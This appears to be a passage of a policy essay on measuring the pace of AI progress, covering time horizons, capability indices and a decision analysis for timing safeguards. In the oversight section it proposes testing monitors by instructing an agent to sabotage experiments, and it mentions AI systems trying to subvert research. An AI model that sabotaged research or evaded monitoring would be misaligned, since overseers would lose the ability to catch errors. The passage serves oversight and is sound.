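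Acting on the fastest measure gives the earliest warning and the most false alarms. Adding a measure can raise the fastest reading but never lower it, so an agency that keeps adding measures will probably find a speed-up eventually. An agency that waits for several measures to agree, including public indices, will act late on a faster pace inside a company, because the indices can't register it until the company releases the models.

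A more basic problem with combining these five figures is that OpenAI's loss and AECI each describe one company, while the ECI frontier describes the industry. An evaluator deciding whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold should use measures of Anthropic. Averaging in OpenAI's loss would be like setting French interest rates by the average of French and Japanese inflation. Evaluators should combine measures only after sorting them by the question they help answer.

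### Agreement between related measures

ECI, Epoch AI's mathematics index and time horizons all began rising faster in 2024, but they cover many of the same models and focus on subjects that companies target in training. ECI and the mathematics index also share a benchmark, FrontierMath. The agreement among the three measures is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it looks.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up across most kinds of work, and has three measures, each with an 80% chance of detecting a general speed-up and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the measures' errors are independent and all three show a speed-up, the analyst should be 99% confident that it is general.

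Now suppose that each measure is as accurate as before, but half of its false alarms come from a shared cause, such as heavier training on coding, that affects all three measures at once. The chance of three false alarms together rises from 0.1% to 5%, and the analyst should be only 72% confident.

Correlated scores alone don't prove that two measures share errors. ECI and time horizons rise together partly because models are improving, as two good measures should. Analysts can get some evidence of whether both would be wrong at the same time by removing the benchmarks they share and recalculating, but this doesn't remove the effect of a shared training target.

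A cautious user could count ECI, the mathematics index and time horizons as one measure because they are related, and count pretraining loss and records of real work as one measure each. As of December 2026, the test-based measures show little change in the industry's pace, while OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a large change. OpenAI's records of real tasks cover too few months to show whether the pace has changed. Grouped this way, the evidence is much more divided than a count of individual charts would suggest.

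### A safeguard that takes 12 months to build

Disagreement between measures matters only if it changes what someone should do. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before public AI models reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was 27 hours, so models are 2.6 doublings away from 167 hours.

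| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Time until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 9.5 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 11.3 months |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | 5 months | 13.1 months |
| METR, March 2025 | 7 months | 18.4 months |

If the safeguard takes 12 months to build and work starts today, it will be ready 6.4 months early at the seven-month doubling time but 2.5 months late at the 3.6-month doubling time.

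To keep the decision simple, suppose only these two paces are possible. Starting now is a mistake if the slower pace is right, because the government could have spent the money later and built a better safeguard. Waiting is a mistake if the faster pace is right, because models will go without the safeguard for longer. Suppose waiting wrongly costs five times as much as starting wrongly, and let *p* be the chance that the faster pace is right. The expected cost of waiting is 5*p*, and the expected cost of starting now is 1 − *p*. Starting now is therefore better if:

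5*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/6

The same rule applies if the costs build up over time, at five units for each month late and one for each month early. With a 30% chance of the faster pace, starting now costs 8.2 units on average, while waiting 6.4 months costs 13.4. With a 10% chance, starting now costs 7.0 and waiting costs 4.5.

Given these costs, the government should start now. To justify waiting, it would have to be at least 83% sure that the seven-month pace was right, and that much confidence is hard to defend when METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months. Forecasts of a slowdown in 2027 could still be right, but they would need to be very reliable to outweigh the higher cost of being late.

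Different costs lead to different thresholds.

| Cost of acting too late, relative to acting too early | Start now if the chance of the faster pace is above |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% |
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 20 times | 5% |

Suppose one adviser gives the faster pace an 80% chance and another gives it 25%. Both would start now if acting too late were five times as bad as acting too early, and both would wait if it were one fifth as bad. Their disagreement affects the decision only if acting too late is between a quarter as bad and three times as bad as acting too early.

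The two paces lead to different decisions only if the safeguard takes between 9.5 and 18.4 months to build. If it takes six months, the government can wait another 3.5 months and still be ready at either pace. If it takes 20 months, it will be late at either pace, so work should start immediately. A 12-month safeguard would be ready in time at either pace if it could be built in nine months, so finding a way to do that could be worth more than a better estimate of the doubling time.

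Waiting a few months for better evidence would not help much. After three months, the best model's time horizon would be about 48 hours at the faster pace and 36 at the slower one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's newer tasks may narrow that range, but it would have to be much narrower to distinguish 36 hours from 48.

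Forecasters can also overreact to a single noisy reading. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but after the result for Opus 4.6 she expected more than 100 hours. The November measurement of 27 hours used different tasks, but it is much closer to her original forecast.

The starting level can matter more than the pace. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours in October. Reaching 167 hours from there would take 6.2 doublings, or 22 months even at 3.6 months each. Starting from 2.2 hours instead of 27 adds 13 months to the estimate, while lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven adds nine. A government therefore has to define its threshold on the same kind of task it uses to measure progress.

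An agency can also weigh these consequences when choosing a rule for combining measures. Acting on the fastest measure makes sense when acting late would do far more harm than a false alarm and the first steps are cheap and easy to reverse. Waiting for several unrelated measures to agree is better when the action is expensive and hard to undo. An agency can use both rules for one danger. For example, it can start designing a safeguard on the first warning, but require companies to use it only after a second kind of evidence supports the warning.

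### Matching measures to decisions

| Decision | Main measure | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber or biological safeguards | Tests of the specific dangerous ability | A broad index, especially once the tests saturate |
| Oversight of automated AI research | Records of what AI does and how well people review it | AECI, time horizons and pretraining loss |
| Labour policy | Employment, pay and records of real work | 80% time horizons on tasks from the occupation |
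| Long-range planning | Long-run trends on several measures | A range of future paces |

For cyber and biological safeguards, the level of the relevant ability matters more than the pace of AI in general. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks, so three doublings would take two years. At METR's latest pace for mostly software tasks, they would take 11 months. The estimates were made nearly a year apart, so some of the difference may reflect faster progress since 2025. But a regulator who used one in place of the other could still get the schedule wrong by a year.

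If a measure underestimates a model's abilities, attackers may get the model before defenders are ready. If it overestimates them, a company may hold back a model that could have helped defenders find and fix weaknesses. Chan and colleagues point out that the same ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who can use it first. Giving defenders early access can reduce the harm from either mistake. Underestimating a model is harder to put right in biology, because nobody can recall a pathogen, while software makers can often repair a flaw after an attack. This difference justifies acting on weaker evidence in biology.

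Once a model gets nearly full marks on a test for a dangerous ability, the developer should assume that the model has that ability and commission harder tests. A continuing rise in a broad index is a reason to write those tests sooner, but the index doesn't measure how dangerous the model has become.

Capability scores are a poor guide to oversight of automated AI research because they measure the AI but not the people checking it. Chan and colleagues focus on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 code changes a week that need human review, and staff can properly review 800, leaving a gap of 200. If the agents' output then doubles and better tools let staff review 1,200, the gap grows to 800. It is four times as large even though staff review more changes and the agents may be no more capable.

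Companies can start with fairly simple records. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and which actions AI agents may take without approval. For a stronger test, a company could instruct an AI agent to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment, then count how often its monitoring systems caught the sabotage. This would measure how well the monitoring works, but not how often an agent would attempt sabotage unprompted. Lorica likewise thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

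Staff surveys are cheap but less reliable. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers said Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, and a later survey gave a fourfold gain for Mythos Preview. An outside estimate put the gain at only 1.6 times. Todd was sceptical of the higher figures partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

If a company underestimates the pace of automation, its reviewers could be overwhelmed, and errors or sabotage could pass into the next generation of models. Overestimating the pace could lead the company to slow useful research or hire reviewers it doesn't need, but that mistake is usually easier to reverse. Cotra thinks a speed-up from AI could compound extremely quickly, which would leave little time to correct an underestimate. A company should therefore check its oversight after an early warning from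 AECI or loss, even if the public indices have not moved.

Labour policy needs almost the opposite approach. Witkin observes that people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But a company that replaced staff because of a 27-hour horizon could find that its agents failed most assignments lasting a few hours, as OpenAI's agents did. Naam therefore wants forecasters to rely on data from real work, now that some companies publish it.

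A government that overestimated the pace might steer students away from jobs that continue to exist or pay for retraining that nobody needs, while if it underestimated the pace, people could lose their jobs faster than they could retrain. Some policies avoid much of this risk by responding to events instead of forecasts. For example, a scheme that pays part of a worker's lost wages can expand when earnings fall. Retraining programmes take longer to set up, so they still need a forecast, preferably one based on tasks from the relevant occupation.

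Long-range plans, such as those for power stations or universities, depend much more on the growth rate than on today's level. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100,000-fold. Fox therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's curve instead of the latest reading.

The same trend can lead to different dates if people define the units differently. Early in 2026, Fox extrapolated from a 12-hour horizon with a seven-month doubling time and expected models to complete week-long tasks in 2028 and year-long tasks in 2031. Those dates fit a week of 168 hours, but METR measures working time. The same trend would reach a working week of about 40 hours in early 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in 2030.

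Planners who assume fast progress may build power stations or data centres years before anyone needs them, while those who assume slow progress may have too little capacity or leave institutions unprepared. Since no measure can reliably project a trend several years ahead, committing to large projects in stages, with set review dates, is safer. Uncertainty about the pace matters less for some plans. Todd thinks existing trends could lead to something like human-level general AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, or in one to two if progress has accelerated. If he is roughly right, a ten-year education plan must allow for both either way.

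### What to ask publishers for

At a minimum, every claim of a speed-up should state a fixed baseline. In their accounts of METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra and Mowshowitz both report that the pace roughly doubled, but they give different baseline periods. Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025, while Mowshowitz says it ran from March 2024 to October 2025. A reader who wanted to apply Anthropic's threshold would need to know which period was correct.

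Publishers should also release the results behind each index. Separate scores for coding, mathematics and other subjects would let readers see where a speed-up comes from and recalculate it with different weights. Readers could also remove benchmarks that two indices share before treating the indices as separate evidence. Results by company would show whether the whole industry had sped up or, as in nostalgebraist's account of 2024, mainly one firm. For pretraining loss, the most useful addition would be results for every company's models on the same unseen text.

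Publishers should give a confidence interval for every score and estimate of pace, and show how the estimate changes under other reasonable methods. When a publisher changes its tasks or formula, it should rescore old models and show the old and new results together.

People watching for a recent speed-up also need results for unreleased models. Companies could publish each model's score and the date its training ended without describing how they built it. They should include disappointing models. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may leave out weak results or report them selectively. Publishing on a fixed schedule would therefore be more informative than making announcements at times companies choose.

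For information too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and, where possible, publish industry-wide totals. Suitable figures include how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Another useful figure is computing's share of spending on AI research, which could rise as AI replaces human labour. It would also rise if chips became more expensive, so interpreting it requires data on chip prices.

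Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Readers would still need to know what these evaluators could not publish. METR set a useful precedent by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should go further and subpoena the full evidence from Anthropic.

Users should also ask whether safety research is speeding up as much as research that makes models more capable. Suppose capability research becomes twice as fast while safety research becomes only 1.2 times as fast. After a year, capability research will have made two years of progress at the old pace, and safety research 1.2 years. Even an accurate index of capability alone would miss that difference. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could begin to track the difference with existing methods, by testing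 AI on both kinds of research and surveying the staff who do each.
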